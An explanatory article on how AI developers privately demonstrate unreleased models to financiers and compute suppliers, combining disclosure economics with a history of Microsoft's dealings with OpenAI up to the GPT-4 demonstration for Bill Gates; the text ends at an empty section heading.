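# How AI developers show unreleased models to investors and compute suppliers

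## Why developers show unreleased models to financiers and suppliers

Developers of advanced AI sometimes demonstrate a new model privately to people who may fund the company or supply its computing power, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. An unreleased model is a working model that the public cannot use, whether or not the developer plans to release it. Showing it to a chosen few is a form of selective disclosure, which means revealing something material to some outsiders while withholding it from everyone else.

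Investors, such as venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies, provide capital. Before investing, they carry out due diligence, which means checking a company's technology, finances and legal position. Afterwards, some hold information rights, contract terms that entitle them to regular reports or access to the company's records. Compute suppliers provide the computing power to train and run models. Cloud providers and data-centre operators can reserve capacity, and chipmakers can promise processors that other customers also want. Lawyers, bankers and outside engineers advise both groups. These advisers don't invest their own money, but a deal can fall through if an engineer is not convinced by the model.

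Some recipients are both investors and suppliers. When OpenAI raised $122bn at a valuation of $852bn, the cloud provider Amazon reportedly committed around $50bn and the chipmaker Nvidia put in $30bn, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI closes $122 billion funding round at $852 billion valuation*. Other investors back competing developers. PoweredbyAI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* counted at least a dozen venture backers of OpenAI that also back Anthropic, and noted that startups typically share confidential information with their direct investors. Clark's *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* reported that OpenAI had privately asked its backers to avoid investing in other model makers. The more common precaution is a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the recipient to pass on or misuse confidential information.

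A private company can choose fairly freely who sees an unreleased model. A listed American company has less freedom because Regulation FD restricts how it may disclose material nonpublic information (information unknown to the market that a reasonable investor would consider important) to selected market participants. Private showings leave few public records. Court records, securities filings and participants' own accounts document some of them, while others are known only from press reports citing unnamed sources.

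### The levels of disclosure

A developer that wants to persuade a financier can stop at any of six levels of evidence. Each level proves more than the last and usually reveals more.

| Level | What it proves | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken claim | Very little, unless the speaker has a record of being right | That a model exists, and roughly what it is good at |
| Benchmark scores (results on standard tests) | Performance on known tasks, if the recipient trusts the testing | How far ahead the developer is, and in which fields |
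| Demonstration run by the developer | That the model has done these particular tasks | Which kinds of task are now within reach |
| Tasks chosen by the recipient | That the ability extends beyond a rehearsed set | The model's weak spots as well |
| Hands-on access | Reliability, speed and failures over many attempts | Enough output to study closely, or to train another model on |
| Hosting or licensing the model | Running costs and behaviour under real use | Hardware needs and, if the deal includes the weights, the model itself |

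The weights are the numbers that training produces; whoever holds them can run the model.

Software companies have long made spoken claims about unfinished products. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, cites a count of 123 important programs announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% reached the market at least six months after the announcement, and 22% at least a year after. Competitors complained that Microsoft had sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. Even so, investors in AI will pay a great deal before there is a product to inspect. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, described a company with nothing for sale that raised $1bn in nine months at a valuation of $6bn.

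Scores are easier to compare than claims, though an outsider still has to trust whoever ran the test. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to report how their internal models score on tests of AI research and software engineering, so that outsiders can spot sudden jumps in ability. Anthropic published detailed results of this kind for its Mythos model before releasing it. Charnock and colleagues warn that the more complex tests are hard to run reliably, that results depend on choices of method, and that the strongest models may already score near the maximum. They write about disclosure to regulators and the public, not investors, but their points about what a disclosure reveals apply to any recipient. A competitor could learn of a new training run well before release from details of a model's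 family and of how a developer divides its computing power. For the most sensitive figures, they recommend confidential reports to regulators or disclosure to third parties under NDAs.

The largest gain in evidence probably comes between the third level and the fourth, when the visitor starts choosing the tasks instead of the developer. Suppose that a model solves 30% of some class of hard problems. A developer that tries about 17 of them in advance can expect to find five that the model solves, and can then show those five to a visitor. If the visitor instead brings five problems drawn at random from the same class, the model solves all of them in about one session in 400. Five successes are therefore strong evidence of the model's ability only when the visitor brings the problems.

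Recipients learn more from hands-on access than from a developer-led demonstration because they can repeat a task, vary it and look for failures on their own. Developers sometimes grant this access through a restricted preview, which gives a chosen group of organisations access before, or instead of, general release. A cloud provider that hosts the model for customers learns the most, because it has to know how much hardware the model needs, and an experienced engineer can use that to estimate something about the model's size and cost.

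### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic reason for not showing everything to anyone who might pay. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell because buyers cannot tell what it is worth to them until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

The paradox arises only if the seller lacks full property rights in the use of the information. With full rights, Arrow noted, showing the information first would do no harm, because the buyer would still need permission to use it. In practice the rights are incomplete, because any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, staff take it with them when they change employers, and the law has great trouble defining where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. So the seller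 withholds information, and a buyer who cannot inspect it uses a rough rule, such as paying the average past value of that class of information, which makes the price too low for good information and too high for poor information.

A demonstration of an AI model partly avoids this paradox, because the viewer can watch the model solve a problem without receiving its weights. The viewer still learns that the result is possible, roughly how good it is and perhaps which line of research produced it. A pension fund can do little with that knowledge except decide what to pay for shares. But a cloud provider that trains its own models could use it to redirect its research, and a fund with a stake in a competitor could pass it on to that competitor. The paradox is therefore most serious with the recipients who understand the technology best, and those are often the ones whose opinion a developer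 most needs.

### Persuading financiers without arming rivals

Unlike Arrow's seller, who was selling the information itself, a developer raising money sells shares and wants investors to believe the information without competitors learning it. In *Innovation and Communication*, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980) describe this problem for a firm that issues new shares to finance an investment whose prospects it knows better than outsiders do. The firm cannot explain the opportunity to investors without also explaining it to potential competitors. If it says nothing, it must sell the shares for less than they are worth.

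The full model in *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) places several such firms in a research race. It assumes that every channel through which a firm can convince outsiders also gives its rivals directly useful knowledge. A firm therefore discloses only part of what it knows, which lets it raise money more cheaply but makes its rivals more likely to succeed. Outsiders find the disclosure believable because a firm without much more knowledge in reserve would lose more by helping its rivals than it would gain from cheaper funding.

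A developer that shows a model privately under an NDA is trying to get around that central assumption by informing financiers and no one else. If the contract holds, the developer can persuade them without revealing the information more widely. But wider disclosure would have made its claims more credible because it involves a sacrifice, so the private demonstration has to be convincing without that support.

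Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, modeled a case closer to Arrow's original. Their seller has know-how but cannot bring it to market, and faces two competing buyers. No patent or trade-secret law protects anything the seller reveals. The buyers know that some sellers have nothing of value, but the seller can put up a bond that it loses if the buyer ends up earning nothing. The seller first reveals part of the know-how to both buyers, who then bid for the rest. Only the winner receives it.

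Under these assumptions sellers with more know-how reveal more, and the buyers pay for what is still hidden. The formula is short. Let k be the chance of success that the seller's full know-how would give a buyer, a the chance that a buyer has without help, P the prize for being the only firm to succeed, and L the bond, which must be smaller than a × P. The seller reveals know-how worth

d = L/P + (1 − L/(aP)) × k

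and earns (k − d) × P on average. With a prize of $100m, a bond of $10m and an unaided chance of 0.2, a seller whose know-how is worth 0.6 reveals 0.4 and earns $20m. One with 0.8 reveals 0.5 and earns $30m. One with nothing to add to the buyers' own 0.2 earns nothing. Halve the bond, and the seller with 0.6 has to reveal 0.5 and earns only $10m. Disclosure is thus an expensive substitute for having money at stake. An impostor gains nothing by copying a better seller, because the contract pays out mainly when the buyer wins the market alone and takes the bond when the buyer earns nothing.

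One of Anton and Yao's examples of partial disclosure is a prototype at a trade show that visitors may watch but not take apart, which closely resembles a demonstration run by an AI developer. They also analyze a version of their model in which the seller approaches a single buyer in private. That buyer still makes a good offer, but only because the seller could otherwise disclose publicly and have two buyers bid against each other. Likewise, a developer that shows its model to one cloud provider is in a stronger position if another could take that provider's place.

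Anton and Yao's model describes a licensing deal better than a funding round, because their seller eventually hands over everything, while an AI developer usually keeps its weights and goes on competing. Stronger firms also don't always reveal more. In Gill's model, a research leader decides whether to show interim results to a follower, who can use them to close part of the gap. For example, if disclosure closes half the gap, a follower at 0.4 who sees a leader's result of 0.8 moves up to 0.6. When competition is weak, development costs are moderate and disclosure helps the follower appreciably, the leader shows promising results to try to drive the follower out, but keeps very good ones secret because they would help the follower too much. Gill's audience is a rival rather than a financier, but the result still gives investors reason to be careful about reading silence as weakness.

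### What proof is worth to a strong developer

In an invented example of these motives, a developer's hidden model is either strong, which makes the company worth $1,500bn, or weak, which makes it worth $500bn. Outsiders think there is a 0.3 probability that the model is strong. Investors who haven't seen it value the company at the average, as Arrow expected: 0.3 × $1,500bn + 0.7 × $500bn = $800bn. All three valuations are post-money, meaning the company's value implied by the price of a funding round, including the new money. The developer wants to raise $60bn.

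| What investors believe | Valuation | Share of the company sold for $60bn | True worth of that share if the model is strong | True worth if the model is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the odds | $800bn | 7.5% | $112.5bn | $37.5bn |
| The model is strong | $1,500bn | 4% | $60bn | $20bn |
| The model is weak | $500bn | 12% | $180bn | $60bn |

If a strong developer can't prove its strength, its owners give up shares worth $112.5bn to raise $60bn. Proof saves them $52.5bn, because they can then raise the same amount by selling shares worth $60bn.

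The sums are realistic in scale. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* that Anthropic raised $65bn at a $965bn valuation in May 2026 while promising its Mythos model within weeks. But the saving is proportional to the amount raised, and not every round is that large. OpenAI reportedly raised $11bn at a $1.25tn valuation in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). If the invented developer needed only $10bn, proof would save it $8.75bn.

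Showing the model also raises the risk of a leak, which could outweigh the saving. If a leak would help a competitor catch up sooner and cost the existing owners $300bn, showing the model pays only if it adds less than 17.5 percentage points to the chance of a leak, because 17.5% of $300bn equals the $52.5bn saving. An increase of 10 points has an expected cost of $30bn and leaves the owners $22.5bn ahead, but an increase of 25 points has an expected cost of $75bn, so they should keep the model private. For the $10bn round, the limit drops to about 3 points, which is a reason to save the fullest demonstrations for the largest deals.

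The calculation can change as more developers show their models, because each one that does makes it more expensive for the next to show nothing. If strong developers routinely show their models, investors will start to treat a developer that shows nothing as weak and value it at $500bn. A strong developer that shows nothing then gives up shares worth $180bn. Proving its strength would save it $120bn, so it should accept up to 40 percentage points of added leak risk to do so.

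A strong developer with no safe way to prove its strength may also decline to raise the money. *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions* (Myers and Majluf, 1984) showed that firms whose managers know more than investors may refuse to issue stock, even when that means passing up a valuable investment. In the example, the owners of a strong developer are better off not raising the money unless the $60bn project brings in at least $52.5bn more than it costs.

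The $52.5bn saving is too low if investors dislike risk, because the example assumes they care only about averages. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value a risky AI investment at its expected value minus the investor's aversion to risk multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome. The standard deviation in the example is about $458bn, so with an aversion of 0.2, uninformed investors would pay only $708bn, and proof would save a strong developer about $67bn. The saving is smaller if investors know more than the bare odds, and real investors know much more because they can use the developer's public models and read its accounts. If they already put the chance of strength at 0.8, proof saves only about $9bn. Hall and Lerner (2009), in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, found that small and new innovative firms face a high cost of capital, which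 venture funds only partly relieve, but that the evidence for large firms is mixed. This motive for showing an unreleased model is probably strongest for a young developer with a large computing bill and no released model.

Much of this also applies to suppliers. A cloud provider that builds a data centre for one customer is betting that the customer's next model will sell. If it has doubts, it asks for prepayments or guarantees, or gives the customer a later place in the queue. The same calculation applies to insiders. In a secondary sale, where an employee or investor sells existing shares and the company receives no new money, the seller gains personally if the buyer believes the unreleased model is strong.

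### Why a weak developer would stage a demonstration

A developer with a weak model also wants investors to believe its model is strong. To raise $60bn, it must sell 12% of the company if investors know the model is weak, but only 4% if they think it is strong. In a company worth $500bn, that 8% difference is worth $40bn, which gives the developer a motive to stage a misleading demonstration. Fraud law and the damage of later exposure reduce the temptation, but they don't help investors tell a strong model from a weak one during the demonstration.

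Eagerness to show a model might suggest that the developer is weak. To (2005) modelled senders of good news whose audience already knows something about them, and found that the worst senders with good news gain the most from reporting it, so doing so can make a sender look bad. The paper tested the idea on academics who call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. It also found that a sender can benefit when a third party reports the news, which may be part of why an outside engineer's verdict is worth having.

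Investors can also pay a lower price to allow for the chance that a demonstration is staged. Suppose that every strong developer can put on an impressive demonstration and that one in five weak developers can fake one. An impressive demonstration then raises the chance that the developer is strong from 0.3 to about 0.68, and the valuation to about $1,180bn, well short of $1,500bn. The strong developer now sells 5.1% of the company and saves about $36bn instead of $52.5bn. A test that no weak developer could pass would save it the other $16bn, so it has a reason to let the visitors bring their own tasks, as long as the extra risk of a leak costs it less than that.

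## 2010 to 2021: DeepMind, OpenAI and the backers who looked inside

### DeepMind before its sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory, in London in 2010. It raised its first money before it had a system to show, so its earliest backers had little to judge except the founders and their plan. Early backers included Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, also invested.

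By 2013 DeepMind had a program that learned to play Atari video games using only the picture on the screen and the score. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error and receives a reward when it does well. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes tests on seven games, in which the program beat earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. The paper appeared in December, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400m and $650m, according to press reports.

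Google's engineers had seen more than the paper. *Genius Makers* (Metz, 2021), a history of the field, describes their visit to DeepMind's office before the purchase. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, asked to look at the company's code. Hassabis was reluctant but agreed, and Dean was satisfied after a short look.

An expert can learn things from code that a game-playing demonstration can't show, such as whether a team builds software that others could extend. Letting an outsider read the code is also risky, because the outsider keeps the knowledge if the deal collapses. Hassabis took that risk with a buyer that wanted the whole company and would soon own the code anyway, but a developer that wants to stay independent has more to lose. DeepMind's sale is the early case that best fits the idea that letting outsiders examine the code brings in money, although Google had other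 reasons to move quickly, including Facebook's interest in buying DeepMind.

### A discount from Microsoft

OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft are much better documented, because Musk sued them both. He had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later accused it of abandoning its mission with Microsoft's help. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and cautioned that the latest exhibits were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Jurors found in May 2026 that Musk had waited too long to bring the claims, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), so the verdict adds little to the record.

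Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took an interest in OpenAI from the start, partly because a competitor was already involved. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, he asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part, having noticed Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, among the donors. AWS was supplying OpenAI with $50m of computing for $10m. As that contract neared its end in 2016, Sam Altman, who led OpenAI alongside Musk, arranged to move the work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. He told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about terms, especially marketing commitments, and that its service wasn't very good technically.

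Microsoft charged OpenAI $10m for computing with a list price of $60m, according to the court exhibits cited in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. An hour on a GPU, the type of processor that trains most AI models, cost OpenAI $0.24 instead of $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15m on the deal over three years.

Microsoft accepted that loss for reasons that had little to do with what OpenAI had built. An internal slide deck from August 2016, which GeekWire described, presented the deal as a chance to win a famous customer for Azure, draw attention to its new GPU service and reach developers who didn't yet use Microsoft's cloud.

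OpenAI used up the computing in about half the expected time, and it already wanted far more. According to OpenAI's own timeline of its dispute with Musk, its leaders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In June 2017 Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, which OpenAI wanted for training a system to beat the best human players at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Musk thought afterward that Microsoft would probably agree.

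In August an OpenAI bot beat an elite professional in a one-on-one match at the game's world championship. Nadella sent congratulations, and Musk promised to make sure people knew about Microsoft's help, according to The American Bazaar's report on Nadella's testimony. Later that month Altman asked Nadella to support the five-on-five version, which would take about $300m of computing at list prices. OpenAI could pay only part of that. Altman offered to form a joint team and predicted that the result would be the most impressive in the history of AI.

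Microsoft had just seen an unusually convincing demonstration. The bot had played in public against a professional who had every reason to want to win, and Microsoft had subsidised the computing. None of the executives who discussed the request seem to have doubted that the system worked.

They objected to the price. Jason Zander, a senior Azure executive, estimated that Microsoft would lose about $150m, ten times the projected loss on the 2016 deal, and called it a non-starter. He wrote that to justify the cost, the deal would have to bring in more than $500m of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently another way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. If that revenue was only meant to cover the loss, he was assuming a profit of about 30 cents on each extra dollar. He saw some value in the publicity that Altman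 and Musk would bring, and was willing to count a moderate loss as marketing.

The subject of the demonstration was also a problem. A victory over a human champion was the most striking result OpenAI could offer, but some of the people it needed to impress didn't want to be associated with it. Microsoft's marketing staff had understood from Nadella's earlier guidance that the company did not want to promote machines beating humans, though Zander thought they were taking Nadella too literally.

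Altman next proposed that OpenAI form a partnership with Microsoft's Xbox games business and share its technology and intellectual property in exchange for more sponsorship of the Dota research. The offer presented Microsoft with Arrow's problem, because it had to decide what the technology was worth before it knew much about it. The Xbox team liked the idea but wouldn't cover the extra $35m to $50m in Azure credits. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud instead.

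### The emails of January 2018

By January 2018 Brett Tanzer, the Microsoft manager who dealt with Altman, had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to sponsor a larger deal. Nadella asked his senior colleagues what they thought. According to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), he wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, or how it would help Microsoft get ahead if OpenAI shared it. He had heard that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs, and he believed that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or other customers. But he complained that Microsoft was only renting OpenAI discounted hardware and was learning nothing it could use in its own work.

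By then, Azure had been OpenAI's primary cloud platform for more than a year. A cloud provider can learn a lot from hosting a developer's work, but it can also count the hours a customer uses without knowing what the customer is training. The 2016 arrangement seems to have given Microsoft no regular view of the research, and its chief executive was relying partly on what Musk told other people.

Harry Shum, the executive who led Microsoft's AI research, recalled visiting OpenAI about a year earlier and seeing no immediate breakthrough in AGI. He said the lab worked mainly on games such as Dota 2 and on robots that learned by observation. He suspected that Altman's enthusiasm for beating human champions came from DeepMind's example.

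Shum was probably right about what there was to see. He visited around the beginning of 2017, when the research that later made OpenAI valuable had barely begun, so there was little of it to show him, however open his hosts were. According to a Wall Street Journal podcast from December 2023, in a transcript on Podchaser, that research started in 2017, when the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford and a small team trained a program on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The program was trained only to predict how a text would continue, but it also learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones without anyone labelling them. This surprising result led OpenAI to build larger programs of this kind, known as language models.

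A visitor to a research laboratory can judge the work in progress, but much of the laboratory's value may lie in work that nobody there has thought of yet. Musk's predictions had also set an absurdly high standard for any visit. Shum might have reached a kinder verdict if he had been looking for a good research team instead of imminent AGI. His email doesn't record what his hosts showed him, and he was writing from memory during an argument about money.

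The others were no more enthusiastic. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was highly sceptical that a breakthrough was imminent and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a "bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had suggested to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that they work together on AI that would extend human intellect instead of beating people at games. The conversation was friendly, but Horvitz sensed little interest.

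Several Microsoft executives still worried about Amazon. Tanzer had noticed that people from OpenAI had recently been in Amazon's part of Seattle. Scott feared that OpenAI would leave angrily and criticise Azure. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to AWS and then produce a big innovation that it shared with Microsoft's competitors. He wrote that before walking away, Microsoft had to be convinced that OpenAI would never create intellectual property that gave its cloud partner a unique advantage.

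Microsoft turned the larger deal down anyway. Nadella testified that as OpenAI's computing bills rose, Microsoft was no longer comfortable treating the discount as a marketing expense, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*. The threat of losing OpenAI to another cloud provider had helped OpenAI get a discount that was expected to cost Microsoft $15m, but it wasn't enough to secure a much larger one when Microsoft's executives saw nothing in the research that they could use.

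### What changed by June 2019

Altman kept trying. In the summer of 2018 he ran into Nadella in a stairwell at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, and pitched him on OpenAI, according to the podcast that Podchaser transcribed. Talks picked up that winter.

Scott had first heard about OpenAI's commercial plans that March and had wondered in an email whether its big donors knew of them. He testified that he had been thinking of his friend Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who sat on Microsoft's board. Later in 2018 Scott had dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. According to GeekWire, Scott said he learned there that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. He said he also learned that Altman was leaving the startup accelerator Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time, and that OpenAI was raising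 $500m and had adopted a "capped-profit" structure, which let investors earn a return up to a limit.

All of this concerned money and people, but it could still have been persuasive because each item was a commitment that somebody would regret if OpenAI failed. Hoffman later recalled being happy to put in about $50m, and Altman was giving up a prominent job. As in Anton and Yao's model, outsiders have more reason to believe someone with something to lose. Scott also knew Hoffman well enough to trust his judgement. But Hoffman was hardly impartial, since he stood to gain if a company whose board he sat on invested in one he had backed.

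Microsoft was still far from committing itself. Scott testified that it had substantial technical, financial, legal and governance due diligence to do. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deal, testified that the company found no conditions related to Musk in its checks. Under cross-examination, Scott said he did not know whether Microsoft's lawyers had looked specifically at compliance with nonprofit law.

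Scott explained why he was worried about Google in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, which was released with Nadella's reply as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). He admitted that he had been highly dismissive when DeepMind, OpenAI and Google's own AI laboratory were competing to pull off the most impressive game-playing stunt, and he called that a mistake. He began to take them more seriously when they used the computing systems they had built for such projects to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

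Scott's main example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had the template for it but still needed about six months to train the large version, which had 340 million parameters, because Microsoft's infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so by the time Microsoft caught up, Google had had a year to put it into products and move on to larger models. Scott could see the results in Google Search, which had just gained 10 percentage points on a measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail, which was getting "scarily good" at completing sentences. He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

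Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to do the OpenAI deal. The evidence that most visibly changed Scott's mind came from a competitor's work rather than a private demonstration. Microsoft's engineers had learned how far behind they were by trying to reproduce something Google had already built, an experience no developer could have staged for them.

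This email is also less open than most of the record to the objection that Musk's lawyers cherry-picked it, because it had already been released in the antitrust case against Google. But it is heavily redacted, and the missing passages may well discuss OpenAI's own models.

In a confidential memo described by GeekWire, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board that month to approve a $1bn investment. Scott warned that Google owed its lead to the systems it had built for training AI, and that Microsoft was struggling to match what Google had done with them. According to an appendix, Microsoft had too little experience and talent to build its own programme quickly or safely without OpenAI.

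He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands were heavy enough to show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Google had such a customer in its own laboratories. OpenAI's need for computing had made it an unprofitable customer in 2017, but was now one of the reasons to invest in it. This also answered Nadella's old complaint, because Microsoft would learn from serving OpenAI even before it used any of the research.

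The financial terms had also changed. In 2017 OpenAI had asked for a discount that would only have cost Microsoft money. In 2019 it offered a share of its profits, exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to its technology. Hood was unimpressed by the cap on profits, which she noted was larger than 90% of public companies, but she expected the main return to come from Azure revenue if OpenAI succeeded.

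Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, disagreed. Nadella testified that Gates clearly wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported Nadella's recollection that Gates had told him Nadella would burn the billion dollars. The deal went ahead in 2019 despite Gates's doubts. OpenAI had another chance to impress him in 2022, when it showed him GPT-4.

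Microsoft was also persuading OpenAI. *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that Altman later said Scott had sold him on the partnership. A developer that needs computing on this scale has to be confident that the supplier can build it, and by Scott's own account, Microsoft had just taken six months to train a model of modest size.

### The language-model demonstrations

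OpenAI showed Microsoft a language model before Microsoft invested. Ben Mann, a researcher who worked on GPT-3, said on a podcast transcribed by Podchaser that his team had to do "a bunch of demos" to convince Microsoft that OpenAI was worth a billion dollars. The team showed Microsoft's leaders examples of coding, creative writing, translation and mathematics, though the mathematics did not work very well. Mann thought the demonstrations had made Microsoft realise that this was something new.

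He didn't name the model. It can't have been the finished GPT-3, because OpenAI trained that on a supercomputer the two companies built after the deal. Mann joined OpenAI only after seeing its February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, an earlier language model, so the demonstrations took place between then and July, when the companies announced the investment. OpenAI had published a small version of GPT-2 but withheld the largest until November 2019, so it may have shown Microsoft the largest version or an experimental successor. Either would count as an unreleased model, but this is an inference from the dates.

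Mann's account deserves some weight because he took part, described specific tasks, and volunteered that one had gone badly. He also had little reason to glorify the deal, which he said had felt "kind of scary" because a large company's incentives differ from a small one's. However, he was speaking more than four years later, after co-founding Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He knew what his team had shown, but he could only guess what Microsoft's executives thought of it, and Microsoft declined to comment for the podcast.

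Nadella's testimony is consistent with Mann's account but does not confirm it. Nadella said that he and Scott had driven the decision because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches at the time. The demonstrations might have led them to that view, or only supported a view they had already formed from Google's progress. The demonstrations may also have been part of the technical due diligence that Scott described, though neither man's account links the two.

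In 2017 Microsoft saw OpenAI's bot win a Dota match in public and refused to lose $150m. In 2019 it invested $1bn after seeing a language model that was bad at mathematics, so the quality of the demonstrations can't explain the difference. The biggest change was in what Microsoft wanted. It had no pressing use for a bot that played Dota, but language models were already improving a competitor's search engine and email, and Microsoft sold both kinds of product.

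Scott's worries about Google explain why Microsoft needed help, but not why it chose OpenAI. A demonstration could have influenced that choice by showing that this small laboratory could build the kind of model Microsoft had struggled to train. The demonstrations probably achieved no more than that. They would have mattered to a buyer that already wanted the technology and had few other places to get it. The same tasks might have made little impression on the executives in January 2018.

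The lack of demonstrations in the reported exhibits is only weak evidence against this. Musk's lawyers were expected to argue that Microsoft invested only once a profit appeared possible, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI’s founding* (2026). Records of engineers admiring a language model would not have supported that argument, so the lawyers had little reason to file them.

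Microsoft's board approved the $1bn investment, and the companies announced the deal in July 2019. The money went to OpenAI's new for-profit arm, and OpenAI agreed to train and run its software on Azure, as Fortune (2019) reported. Microsoft also got an option to invest another $1bn.

Microsoft's $1bn made up 85% of what investors had put into OpenAI's for-profit arm, which implies that everyone else together had contributed only about $180m. OpenAI may have had several cloud providers to choose from, but few backers were ready to pay on the scale it needed. GeekWire reported that Nadella later testified that Microsoft had taken an enormous risk on a laboratory no one else was willing to fund, which overstates the case, since Hoffman and others had invested.

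### The undisclosed deal of March 2021

Within six months of Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, its best-known model at the time, and Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the model in 2020. Because of this involvement, Microsoft no longer had to rely on a visit or a staged demonstration when the companies negotiated again in early 2021.

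Altman's surviving emails from those talks are about money. In February 2021 he told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was happy to move significantly from the term sheet, which outlined the proposed deal. He said he wanted to make them "a bunch of money" as quickly as possible so that they would be keen to invest again soon. In March the two companies agreed on an investment of up to $2bn.

The public did not learn of that deal until January 2023, when Microsoft revealed it while announcing a larger investment. For 22 months, outsiders lacked a useful clue about OpenAI's unreleased work. Competing developers and cloud providers could study GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a published paper, but they did not know that Microsoft, the outside company most familiar with the unreleased work, had agreed to invest up to twice as much as before.

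## 2022 to early 2023: GPT-4 shown privately before its release

By the middle of 2022 Microsoft had twice agreed to invest in OpenAI, but Bill Gates still doubted that OpenAI's language models would have much practical use. Gates had left Microsoft's board in 2020, but he told the Forbes journalist Konrad that he still spent about a tenth of his time at the company, meeting the teams that plan its products. He was an adviser, and Microsoft provided the money for OpenAI's next round.

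### A test that Gates chose

Gates had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016 and had seen its Dota bot, its robot arm and GPT-2. In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, he recalled doubting that even GPT-3 could lead to a model that learned from a biology book as a person does. He had thought researchers would first have to invent a more explicit way of storing knowledge in a program.

In June 2022 Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school students with a top score of 5. The model had to answer questions it hadn't been specifically trained for. On his podcast, Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates (2023), Gates said he had told OpenAI that he would pay no attention until the model scored a 5. He thought that would give him about three years to work on HIV and malaria.

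Altman and Brockman got in touch in late August, and in early September they brought an early version of GPT-4 to a dinner at Gates's house. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates writes that OpenAI's team asked the model 60 multiple-choice questions from the exam and it got 59 right. It also answered six open-ended questions, and an outside expert gave the test a 5. The group then asked what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought the reply was probably better than most people in the room would have managed. He decided he had seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which a programmer had shown him in 1980.

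Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, was also there. In Axios' *Microsoft executive VP bets big on AI* (2025), he said the dinner was in August and that he, Gates, Nadella and Rajesh Jha, another senior Microsoft executive, each took a turn trying to stump the model. Gates remembered about thirty people being there, which is compatible with Guthrie's account, since Guthrie may have named only those who took part.

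Gates's own dates for the dinner vary more. In 2025 he said it came about six months after his challenge, which would put it in December. His essay gives September, which is probably right because he wrote it within seven months of the dinner. Gates and Guthrie also remember the question about the sick child differently. In Guthrie's version, Gates asked the model to play a doctor explaining a diagnosis to the child's parents.

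Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told Microsoft Research (2023) that he first saw the model when Brockman demonstrated an early version, codenamed Davinci 3, on AP biology questions. Lee noticed that the model used the word "because" and gave causes and effects to rule out the wrong answers. He asked Eric Horvitz, who was sitting next to him, where this reasoning was coming from, and Horvitz had no idea. Lee gave no date or place, so OpenAI may have given the biology demonstration more than once.

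### What Microsoft's staff could do with the model

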